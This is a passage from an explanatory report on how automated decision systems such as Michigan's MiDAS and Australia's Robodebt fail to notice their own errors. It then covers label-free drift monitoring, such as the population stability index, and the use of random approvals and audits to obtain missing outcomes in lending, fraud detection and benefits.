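Many people did not learn of the finding until the 30 days had passed. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits in June 2013 and had agreed to receive notices electronically. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. A year later it found her guilty of fraud because she had not replied, and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's letters to an address she had left. The state took $5,984 from her refunds and wages, though she said she learned of the finding only in 2017. She admitted misreporting her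 wages but denied doing it on purpose.

The questionnaire also limited what the agency could learn from people who did reply. A consulting firm had advised the agency to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one saying that the overpayment was a mistake. The firm also wanted the form to make clear that a reply was required, but the new version did not warn people that Michigan would treat silence as proof of fraud. Card networks use the opposite default and treat a payment as legitimate unless someone reports it.

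After legal and political pressure, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined every unappealed fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases nobody appealed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

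The reversals total about 44,000, or 70% of the cases. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total. Even if the original findings in all of those cases had been wrong, appeals would have exposed only about a tenth of the faulty findings.

The appeals that judges heard were a clear warning. *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016) reported that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of the fraud cases that state auditors counted, and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%. The success rate of appeals greatly overstated the error rate in the worked example, but in Michigan it was not far above the 70% error rate that the agency later found among people who had not appealed. The appeals alone could not have shown that the two rates were so close.

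The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, applies only to decisions the computer made alone. It comes from an earlier review, which the Associated Press (2017) reported as covering 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The final review's 85% error rate is based on almost twice as many computer-only decisions.

The agency said that in most reversals people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended fraud, so a reversal does not mean that the person owed nothing. Others were harmed by a crude calculation. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the cases with some staff involvement, the agency attributed 72% of reversals to averaging wages over a whole quarter. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then loses her job, averaging assigns her $500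 in wages for every week, including the eight in which she truthfully reported none.

Human judgement may partly explain the lower reversal rate for cases that went to an investigator, but those cases differed from the others to begin with. Staff who made fraud findings applied the same rules as the computer, so they could repeat its errors without noticing.

Complaints were public well before any of these figures. In April 2015 a legal advocacy group sued the agency, and its lead lawyer objected that the findings did not explain the source of the supposed discrepancy (Michigan Public, *Lawsuit*, 2015). The backlog of appeals peaked that month at more than 26,000 cases. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and the 93% figure appeared in December 2016, about 20 months after the lawsuit. A separate class action ended only in January 2024, when a judge approved a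 $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

In 2023, however, a federal appeals court ruled for two of the state's supervisors against the four plaintiffs who remained in Cahoo's case. The opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, held that the supervisors were immune from the suit because the agency had sent these plaintiffs notices and offered them an appeal before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards. Sending a notice may be enough in law, but an agency that wants to hear about its mistakes needs people to read and understand the notice.

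### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made a similar averaging error on a larger scale, and lawyers gave early warnings. Its Robodebt scheme looked for people it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then claimed benefits until June would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

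The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. According to an overview in its catalogue record, it found that the department's use of income averaging gave inaccurate results and did not follow the law on calculating income. Mortgage Business reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

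The first legal warning came before the scheme began. Bill Shorten, the minister who presented the Commission's findings and a political opponent of the scheme, said the initial legal advice was that the scheme did not comply with the legislation. Later warnings came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Initial legal advice is that the scheme does not accord with the legislation |
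| July 2015 | The scheme begins as a pilot |
| 2016 | Tribunal rulings start to question the legal basis for averaging |
| September 2016 | The department launches the online version |
| End of 2016 | The scheme faces heavy public criticism |
| 8 March 2017 | Tribunal member Terry Carney gives the first of five rulings explaining why it is unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averaging alone |
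| June 2020 | The scheme ends |

The department therefore continued for more than four years after the first warning, and for 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

The tribunal's procedures help explain how this was possible. A first-level ruling settled one person's debt but left the method in place for everyone else. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a Federal Court of Australia speech by Justice Kyrou, explains that the tribunal held these hearings in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish the decisions. A person who received a debt notice in 2018 therefore could not look up and quote Carney's reasoning from the year before.

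The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level if it thought Carney was wrong, but it did not. The Canberra Times quotes the Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. An appeal would have made the cases public, so by accepting each defeat the government avoided bad publicity and a ruling it would have found harder to ignore.

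The rulings were also few compared with the debts. Australia's Department of Social Services reports in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Commission counted at least 424 tribunal cases that went against averaging. That is about one for every thousand people who received an unlawful debt. An official who looked only at the reversal rate could have mistaken it for the normal error rate of a large programme. But Carney's rulings concerned the method, and a sound legal objection to the method applies to every debt based on it, however few people object.

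### Missing information and ignored information

Michigan and Australia had different problems, although each also had some of the other's. When Mendyk's questionnaire went to an old address, the agency never received her account of what had happened. It might have obtained that account through better notices or a phone call. In 15% of the reversals in Michigan's interim review, the agency had obtained new information by contacting the claimant.

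Agencies also failed to act on information they had already received. Between late 2014 and October 2016, the post office returned several of the agency's letters to Mendyk, including one that demanded about $30,000, and the state went on collecting from her. In a further 7.5% of the reversals, the agency had received relevant information after its decision but did not use it until the review. Robodebt was mainly a failure of this kind. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress. Complaints were therefore missing there too. But the department already had the legal advice and the tribunal's reasoning, so a few thousand more appeals would have repeated an objection it had already rejected.

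An organisation that ignores complaints needs a duty to respond to adverse rulings, or an outside body that can halt the process, rather than more data. Its problem is easy to mistake for a lack of data because it can always ask for more.

### Disputes over credit reports

Credit reporting shows how much the number of known errors depends on who looks for them. A credit report is a credit bureau's file on a person's borrowing, which lenders rely on to decide later credit applications. Few people read their own report unless something goes wrong.

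A US Federal Trade Commission study reported in December 2012 avoided this filter by sampling people with credit files at random. The 1,001 who agreed to take part reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 21% obtained a correction after disputing it. The score changed for 13%, and for about 5% it changed enough that a lender might have offered better terms. The study is old, and people who suspected a mistake may have been more willing to take part. It also counts an error as confirmed only if a bureau changed the report, so it leaves out valid disputes that a bureau rejected.

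In a follow-up that the Commission published in 2015, 84 of 121 participants with unresolved disputes still believed their reports were wrong, and half of those 84 planned not to pursue their disputes further.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises the credit bureaus, found in 2021 that disputes over credit files were more common among young people, people with low credit scores and residents of mainly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. These groups may have more errors in their files. They may also be refused credit more often, which gives them a reason to check their files.

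Complaint totals are harder still to interpret. In 2024 the same agency received over 3 million complaints about financial companies, more than four fifths of them about credit or consumer reporting. In 2019 the three national credit bureaus reported granting relief in nearly 25% of the credit report complaints that the law required them to review. By 2021 the figure was below 2%. Credit reports can't have become that much more accurate in two years. The bureaus suspected that credit repair companies were submitting many of the complaints, and had changed how they handled complaints. Even a record of millions of complaints can therefore reflect who files them and how companies process them more than it reflects the number of errors.

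### Making complaints usable

Despite these defects, complaints can reveal errors that outcome statistics miss. A lender learns that an approval was bad when the borrower stops paying, but no later event shows that a fraud finding was wrong. If Michigan or Australia had judged its system by the money it recovered, each wrongful debt would have counted as a success. The people affected also described damage that neither system measured. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists lost homes, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and failed credit checks that continued years after the accusation.

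A single well-explained complaint can expose a faulty rule. If one claimant shows that averaging credited her with wages for weeks she did not work, an analyst can search for every other case decided the same way. This requires the agency to record why each appeal succeeded. In a 2017 interim review, Michigan's agency sorted 6,872 reversals by reason and traced almost 5,000 to averaging. It could have sorted successful appeals this way from the first months of MiDAS. After Robodebt, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Learning from merits review*, advised all Australian agencies subject to tribunal review to learn from rulings systematically instead of treating each as a separate dispute.

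Publishing rulings lets outsiders do the same work if the agency won't. If the tribunal had published its rulings without names, lawyers could have seen in 2017 that its members were repeatedly rejecting the same method. The department could still have used the method, but continuing quietly would have been much harder.

Neither step provides information about people who never object, just as a "not interested" button provides none about users who don't press it. An agency can learn about these people by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. With a sample of 400 unappealed fraud penalties, Michigan's agency could have estimated that between about 65% and 75% deserved reversal. The agency reviewed 14,454 cases in roughly the first four months of 2017, so at that pace 400 would have taken less than a week.

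## Can errors be detected before the outcomes arrive?

Michigan's agency could recheck its old fraud findings at any time because the facts of each case already existed. A lender can't recheck a loan it made last month, because the borrower hasn't had time to default. But it has this month's applications and its model's scores for them, and several methods use these to look for signs of error before outcomes arrive. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and noted that when labels are unavailable, organisations use changes in a model's inputs and predictions as proxies for its performance.

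### The population stability index

Lenders most often use the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into groups, by score or by a feature such as income, and compares each group's share of applicants today with its share when the lender built the model. If qⱼ is the old share of group j and Pⱼ the new one, then

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ).

A group whose share has not changed contributes zero, and every other group contributes a positive amount, so growth in one group can't cancel a decline in another.

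In the earlier example of covariate drift, a phone app attracted younger people and the share of customers with a long credit history fell from 80% to 50%. The index is

(0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.416.

If the share had fallen only to 70%, the index would be 0.054. In practice there are usually more groups. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes a version whose groups each hold about 10% of the original data.

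According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), the earliest known reference to the index is a 1994 work by Lewis, who named it and popularised a set of thresholds. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give them in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change in the population, 0.1 to 0.25 a slight change, and above 0.25 a substantial change. The customary threshold of 0.2 appears to be a stricter variant of Lewis's 0.25. It is a rule of thumb, and Solozobov notes that it has no theoretical grounding and no known error rate.

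A fixed threshold also ignores the number of applicants. With ten equal groups and 100 applicants a month, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 in more than a third of months. With 2,000 applicants, chance would rarely push it above 0.01, so a lender could detect a real change in its applicants long before the index reached 0.1.

Lenders need to monitor individual features as well as the score. Suppose applicants become younger, which raises their estimated risk, but also earn more, which lowers it. The average score may stay the same even though the population has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that an analyst who checks only the average predicted default rate would miss the change.

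### Estimating accuracy without labels

The stability index measures how much the applicants have changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate. Confidence-based performance estimation, available in the open-source tool NannyML, estimates the model's accuracy by assuming that its own probabilities are correct.

Suppose a fraud model flags 20 payments out of 1,000, giving each a 70% chance of being fraudulent and each of the other 980 a 0.5% chance. If those probabilities are right, the flagged payments include 14 frauds, and the model has missed about 5 among the rest. Before any customer reports a fraud, an analyst can therefore estimate that 70% of the alerts are correct, that the model catches 14 of about 19 frauds (74%), and that it classifies 98.9% of all payments correctly.

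The estimate requires calibration, meaning that about 70% of the payments the model gives a 70% chance of fraud are fraudulent. If the model is calibrated for every kind of case, the method still works under covariate drift. For example, when the lender's mix of long and short credit histories moves from 80:20 to 50:50, the average predicted default rate rises from 5% to 6.5%, which is the rate the lender will eventually observe.

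Importance weighting gives the same answer without relying on the model's probabilities. The lender takes 1,000 old loans with known outcomes. Of the 800 borrowers with a long history, 32 defaulted, and of the 200 with a short history, 18 defaulted. The lender counts each loan in the first group 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times and each loan in the second group 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times, so that each group makes up half the sample, as in the new mix. The weighted number of defaults is 20 + 45 = 65, or 6.5%. The lender can also compare the model's predictions with these weighted outcomes to find out whether the model was badly calibrated for one of the groups all along.

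Both calculations assume that each kind of borrower still repays at the same rate as before, meaning that P(y | x) has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels.

Other methods assume that change is gradual. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) links current cases to earlier ones whose labels are known. Even when change is gradual, the error of its performance estimate may grow in proportion to elapsed time, so the estimate could be least reliable at the end of a long period without labels. The paper recommends collecting some true labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain.

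Another approach is to run two models on the same cases and record how often they disagree. If disagreement rises from 5% to 12%, at least one model has probably not learned to handle the new cases. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and two models trained on the same outdated outcomes may make the same ones.

### Why a change in repayment alone is invisible

The larger lender from the earlier example makes 2,000 loans a month, and its default rate rises from 4% to 6%. Suppose its model sorts borrowers into three bands, and the rate rises in all three.

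| Predicted default rate | Loans per month | Defaults before | Defaults after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 30 |
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 36 |
| 9% | 400 | 36 | 54 |
| All bands | 2,000 | 80 | 120 |

The three bands still contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the loans, so the stability index is zero. The average predicted default rate and the estimate from importance weighting are both still 4%. A second model given the same applications would disagree with the first exactly as often as before. Every monitor would show a healthy system even though the lender's losses from defaults had risen by 50%.

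A more sophisticated method would do no better. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the main argument in four steps.

1. Let T be any number that the lender calculates from new applications. T can also use the model and old records, since these are fixed.
2. Compare two situations in which the same kinds of people apply equally often. In one 4% of borrowers will default, and in the other 6%.
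3. How often T takes any given value depends only on which applications arrive. Since these follow the same pattern in both situations, so does T.
4. An alarm that goes off when T passes some threshold therefore goes off equally often in both. If the lender sets it to give a false alarm in 1% of months, it will also go off in only 1% of the months in which the default rate has risen.

More applications would not help, because they would only describe the applicants more precisely. But this applies only to a change that does not affect the applications. If higher rents also led people to ask for larger loans, the lender could notice that. It would still need outcomes to learn whether those borrowers repaid less often.

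The argument also doesn't apply to signals that carry information about outcomes, such as early missed payments or complaints. Solozobov rates disagreement as a moderately good detector of concept drift, but the argument does apply to disagreement between two fixed models. Disagreement could reveal concept drift if the lender had trained one model on newer outcomes, but then the lender would be learning from labels.

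Criminals have a reason to cause this kind of change. If they learn to make a stolen card's purchases resemble the owner's, payments look the same as before but more of them are fraudulent. Buy-now-pay-later debts that lenders can't see can have a similar effect, even when no one intends to deceive.

### Artificial drift in 590,000 card payments

Solozobov tested several label-free monitors on 590,540 online card payments made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods. The monitors measured changes in the model's scores, its confidence and 52 features of the payments.

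He then altered the data to create three kinds of drift. For covariate drift, he added random noise to three features. For mixed drift, he added noise and changed some of the fraud labels. For concept drift, he left the features alone and relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate, until the fraud rate in the last period was 0.2%. The table compares the monitors' results with the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds caught.

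| Change to the data | Periods in which the monitors reacted | F1, first period | F1, fifth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Covariate drift | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Mixed drift | 5 of 5 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Concept drift | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The monitors never detected the most damaging change, but they flagged covariate drift in the first period, when it had not damaged the model. The miss was certain in advance because only the labels had changed and the monitors did not use them. The miss confirms that the software worked as intended but adds nothing to the proof.

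Detection of the other two changes was perfect, but it relied on a comparison that a bank could not make. Solozobov counted a change as detected if a combined score fell at least 0.05 below its value for the same period without the change. A bank has only the data from the month as it happened. In the first period, covariate drift lowered the score from 0.751 to 0.653, but even without drift the score fell to 0.607 a month later. A bank that saw 0.653 could not have known whether the cause was drift or the ordinary passage of time.

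Solozobov devised that combined score and calls it evidence sufficiency. It is a weighted average of how many labels have arrived, how recent they are, how reliable the model seems and how closely current cases resemble the old ones. The score falls further if too few labels have arrived or the model seems too unreliable.

In a separate simulation, he calculated how the score would decline over blind periods of 30 to 180 days. After 60 days it was 0.418 without drift, 0.346 with covariate drift, 0.290 with mixed drift and 0.242 with concept drift. By day 180 it was at most 0.040 in every case. These figures follow largely from formulas he chose, including one that halves the value of old labels about every 35 days, so they illustrate his assumptions and don't measure how quickly a real bank's evidence loses its value.

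The study is a single-author preprint that uses one data set and only artificial drift. Real drift may be slower and affect many features slightly. The model was deliberately simple and performed poorly from the start, so the results are weak evidence of how well a good model's confidence would track its accuracy.

### False alarms

Organisations that process many cases can detect changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender whose applicants were 50% men when it built its model and are now 50.5% men. The stability index for this change would be 0.0001. With 100,000 applicants in each sample, a standard statistical test gives a 0.15% probability of such a difference arising by chance. The lender can be confident that the change is real, but few people would rebuild a model because of it.

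*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in working systems. The IBM researchers monitored three models that forecast each product's average daily sales at each location over the following week. They could compare the forecasts with actual sales seven days later. They applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, to each forecast and several of the inputs.

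In one data set of about 332,000 product and location combinations, a gap of 0.33 percentage points was enough for statistical significance. By 20 March 2022, 13 days after training, the widest gap between the old and new forecasts was 6.5 points. A gap that large was extremely unlikely to arise by chance, yet the model's errors had remained stable. Every test across all three data sets was highly significant, but none detected a change that mattered in practice.

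The study covers less than a month, and none of the models got worse in that time. It is therefore good evidence that statistical significance is a poor reason to raise an alarm, but it can't show whether the same tests would have warned of a real decline.

Changes in record-keeping can also set off an alarm. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry. Many people will look riskier, although none of them has become less likely to repay.

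An analyst usually needs information from outside the model to explain an alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave and suddenly records fewer visits from young people. An advertising campaign aimed at older customers may have changed the mix of visitors for a week, in which case nobody needs to act. A competitor's sale may have changed what young customers want, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a software fault may have corrupted the visit counts. All three would raise the same alarm, but a marketing calendar and an error log could help tell them apart.

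Frequent alarms that lead to nothing wear down the people who receive them, which practitioners call alert fatigue. A lender can reduce it by deciding in advance how large a change would matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a measure that takes the largest proportional change in any group's share and compares it with a limit the lender sets. The lender can set a tighter limit for a model that controls large loans than for one that selects customers for a mailing. This prevents alarms over trivial changes, but a large, harmless change can still trigger one.

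### Comparing the monitors with outcomes that came later

A better test of label-free monitoring is to compare its results with the labels that eventually arrive, without adding artificial drift. Solozobov's two studies contain enough data for a rough comparison.

In the unaltered card payments, his monitors estimated the model's reliability for each period without using labels. The estimate and the F1 score are on different scales, but they should rise and fall together. They moved in the same direction in only one of the four period-to-period changes. In the second period, the estimate dropped from 0.766 to 0.663, while the F1 score rose slightly to its highest value, 0.182. Five periods are too few to establish that the estimate is useless, and the F1 scores varied little, but the comparison gives no reason to rely on it.

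The other study, by Solozobov, covers about 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. He trained a model on loans from 2008 and compared each later year with 2008. The table shows selected years from the unaltered data.

| Year | Stability index of scores | Stability index of features | Loans that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 13% |
| 2010 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 13% |
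| 2012 | 0.49 | 1.65 | 16% |
| 2013 | 1.03 | 1.89 | 16% |
| 2015 | 0.62 | 1.44 | 20% |
| 2017 | 0.82 | 1.68 | 27% |
| 2018 | 0.76 | 1.96 | 25% |

Borrowers changed a great deal and the default rate eventually doubled, but the size of the index was a poor guide to when defaults would rise. In 2009 the feature index was already twice the study's alarm threshold of 0.25, and in 2010 it doubled while the default rate stayed the same. Between 2013 and 2015 the score index fell by 40% as the default rate rose from 16% to 20%. All four of the study's monitors were above their thresholds in every year from 2012, so a lender following them would have had a continuous alarm for seven years.

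Few lenders would keep a model unchanged for a decade, and Solozobov describes the design as a stress test. A lender that retrained every year would compare each year with a more recent one and get lower values. A rising default rate also doesn't prove that the model got worse, since the model may have predicted part of the rise. A proper test would compare each year's predicted default rate with the actual rate, as Kiefer and Mayock did for mortgages, but Solozobov's study does not report that comparison.

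Solozobov added artificial drift to these loans. In all ten years, every monitor gave identical readings for covariate drift, which changes only the applicants' characteristics, and mixed drift, in which he also changed up to 20% of the default labels. An alarm can therefore show that the applicants have changed, but not whether their repayment behavior has also changed.

### How much a lender can conclude during the blind period

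A lender can use label-free monitoring to detect a broken data feed as well as a change in the applicants. The lender can also use it to calculate a provisional default rate, assuming that each kind of borrower repays as before. If the forecast is 6.5% instead of 5%, the lender could set aside more money for losses, or limit lending to the growing group until the first outcomes come in.

The lender can't test that assumption before then. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring if changes in repayment usually alter the applications too. Suppose repayment has a 10% chance of having worsened in any quarter, half of such changes also alter the applications enough to set off an alarm, and the alarm goes off in 20% of quarters when repayment has not worsened.

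After an alarm, the probability that repayment has worsened is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.18), or about 22%. After a quarter without an alarm, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.72), or about 6.5%. The monitor gives the lender some information, but an alarm is still more likely to be false than true, and a quarter without one lowers the original 10% probability by only about a third. If changes in repayment never affected the applications, the probability would stay at 10% with or without an alarm.

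A lender's managers should therefore not treat a low stability index as evidence that the model is accurate. If a risk report calls a model "stable" while the outcomes of recent loans are still unknown, it should specify that the mix of applicants is stable and give the date of the newest loans whose outcomes the lender has seen.

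## What does it take to obtain the missing outcomes on purpose?

A lender that would otherwise refuse everyone in a group can find out how the group would repay by lending to some of its members. It has to choose them at random, regardless of the model's scores, so that the people who get loans resemble those who don't.

Suppose, as before, that a model puts a group's default rate at 30%, the true rate is 12%, and 500 members apply each month. On each $1,000 loan, the lender earns $150 if the borrower repays and loses $600 if she defaults. It therefore breaks even at a default rate of 20%, which it uses as its cutoff. The lender now approves 50 of one month's applicants at random.

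| | If the true rate is 30% | If the true rate is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults among the 50 | 15 | 6 |
| Result of the test | $3,750 loss | $3,000 profit |
| Result of lending to the whole group for a year | $450,000 loss | $360,000 profit |

If the model is right, the test costs $3,750. If the model is wrong, the lender loses $360,000 in profit each year it keeps refusing the group. The test is therefore worth its cost even if the lender sees only a 2% chance that the true rate is 12%.

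Fifty loans are enough to expose an error this large. Eight or fewer defaults would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 30%, but about 86% of the time if it were 12%. Six defaults would not prove that the group is profitable, though, because a group with a 20% default rate would produce six or fewer about one time in ten. The lender should make about 200 more loans before lending to everyone in the group.

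When a lender has refused most of its applicants, lending to even a small random sample of those refused greatly reduces uncertainty about the overall default rate. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports 53,367 Lending Club loans from 2012 with known outcomes, including 8,644 defaults, and 337,277 refusals. Without further assumptions, the default rate across all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%. If Lending Club had also lent to 1,000 of the refused applicants at random, or 0.3% of them, the uncertainty would have shrunk from 86 percentage points to about 5.

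### A South African lender reconsiders 787 refusals

The loans that Monedo approved without scoring provided data of this kind, and a South African lender ran a formal experiment in 2004. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, report that its managers suspected branch staff of being too strict. Loan officers at eight branches sorted the new applicants they refused into 705 clear refusals and 787 marginal ones. A computer then selected some of the marginal applicants at random for them to approve, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest.

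The computer selected 325 people, but the officers, whose pay depended partly on how their loans performed, approved only 172 of them. Of those 172, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the new borrowers the officers had approved in the normal way. The lender made an estimated profit of about $32 per loan, which its managers considered worthwhile.

Many of the marginal refusals were therefore mistakes from the lender's point of view. But the officers probably chose the most promising of the 325, so the repayment rate for all 787 might have been lower. The experiment also provided no outcomes for the 705 clear refusals. The profit depended on an interest rate of 200% a year, and a bank that charged 10% would have lost money on the same borrowers.

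### Random approval near the cutoff

Stripe, a payments company, lets through a random share of the payments that its fraud model would block. Manapat explains the method with invented figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Out of a million payments, 100,000 have a risk score above 50, the blocking threshold. The company lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each one represents 20 similar payments, so the company can estimate that 80,000 of the high-scoring payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50. The model therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

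The company also counts each of these payments 20 times when it trains the next model, so that the training data represent the payments it blocked.

Letting through the same share of payments at every score wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends letting through many payments just above the cutoff and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. The company can set a monthly budget for the resulting fraud. In lending, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) similarly limits how often a lender approves people below its cutoff and how far below the cutoff they can be.

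These limits save money but can leave errors undetected. A lender that experiments only near its cutoff can learn whether to move the cutoff a little, but if the model badly misjudges a group, everyone in that group may score too low to be included in the experiment.

Random approval also produces few outcomes for small groups. Suppose a lender approves a random 1% of the 5,000 people it would otherwise refuse each month, which gives it 50 loans. If a misjudged group makes up 1% of those 5,000 people, the lender will approve one member every two months on average and need more than eight years to collect 50 outcomes. If it already suspects that it is misjudging the group, it can collect them in a month by giving all 50 loans to the group's members.

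How much continuous testing reduces performance depends on the share of decisions made at random. In a simulated benchmark for debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8% of decisions at random lowered the system's score by about 0.5%. *JUBILEE* did not evaluate the full effect on cash collected, so this is only a rough indication that the loss can be small.

*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) suggests that a lender may sometimes learn enough without deliberately randomizing its decisions. In its simulations, an algorithm that always approved the applicants it rated best failed to learn when it made one loan per round from a fixed pool. It did better when it made several loans per round and new applicants kept arriving, because it lent to a wider range of people. This is little help to a lender whose cutoff excludes an entire group every month.

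### Random recommendations and holdout groups

A recommendation system can obtain its missing outcomes with less harm, since a poor recommendation usually wastes only a moment of the user's attention. Suppose a podcast app shows 1,000 users only jazz podcasts, which they click on 10% of the time, because it estimates that they would click on only 5% of history podcasts. Their true rate for history is also 10%. If the app shows each user one randomly chosen history podcast, it can expect about 100 clicks instead of the 50 it predicted. The standard deviation at a 5% click rate is about 7 clicks, so the error would be obvious. If the estimate had been right, the app would have received about 50 fewer clicks than by showing jazz.

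Random recommendations show how people react to items they would not otherwise see, but not whether the whole system makes them better off. For that, an operator needs a holdout group, a random set of people kept off the new system for a long time. Suppose an app with two million users keeps 20,000 of them on its old system for a year. If 70% of the holdout group and 71% of everyone else still use the app at the end, the difference is about three standard errors. Spotify's podcast test also used random groups, but lasted only two months.

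A Nigerian digital lender compared random groups to find out how loans affected borrowers (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*). Between August 2019 and February 2020, it enrolled 8% of its new applicants, 46,937 people. It approved half of them whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual rules to the other half. Without the second group, the researchers could not have told whether a change in borrowers' lives was due to the loans.

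A lender can also keep using its old model for some applicants after it adopts a new one. The lender then sees outcomes for people whom only the new model would refuse, but not for people whom both models refuse, so this can't replace random approval.

### Random audits

Random approval changes what happens to a person, whereas a random audit changes only how thoroughly someone checks the case. An audit is therefore easier to justify, but it works only if the fact being checked already exists. An auditor can check whether a benefit claim is valid, but not whether a new borrower will repay a loan.

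Investigators who check only the most suspicious cases don't find out which of the others were fraudulent, just as a lender that approves only the safest applicants doesn't find out which of the others would have repaid. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates most suspicious may never learn the true pattern of fraud. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with a higher probability for suspicious ones. The insurer would still find plenty of fraud but would also check some claims that look innocent.

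Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) randomly checks some requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff review a mix of requests flagged by a model and requests from a random control group. They don't see a risk rating or know which requests the model flagged, so they have no reason to look harder at those. The department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud as random selection. Even so, if 2% of random requests were fraudulent, only about 6% of flagged ones would be, and the other 94% would be false alarms. When staff cleared a flagged request, the claimant typically waited one day longer for the money.

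The department treats a flag as correct if a staff member then declines the request, so a wrongly declined request counts as a success for the model. Mistakes in the investigations also make a random audit less reliable.

The department also compared groups of claimants, and the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model referred too many people aged 45 or over and too many non-UK nationals. A large enough random sample could also show whose frauds the model misses, which the department's measure of correct referrals can't do because it covers only flagged requests.

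The department also doesn't know exactly how much fraud there is. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to MPs from the department's top official, says the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the share of advances that are fraudulent. The department's estimate of fraud and error for 2024–25 runs from zero to £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid. If the true share of fraud were 3%, thorough checks of 2,000 random requests would measure it to within about 0.75 percentage points. That would be roughly £6 million either way if fraudulent and honest requests were for similar amounts.

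### Limiting losses while the outcomes mature

Random selection provides outcomes that would otherwise never exist, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner. If the lender makes its 50 test loans in January 2027, it will learn the results in January 2028. In the meantime it will refuse about 6,000 more members of the group, 5,280 of whom would repay. Stripe also has to wait for cardholders to dispute payments it lets through, and Manapat allows 60 days for this.

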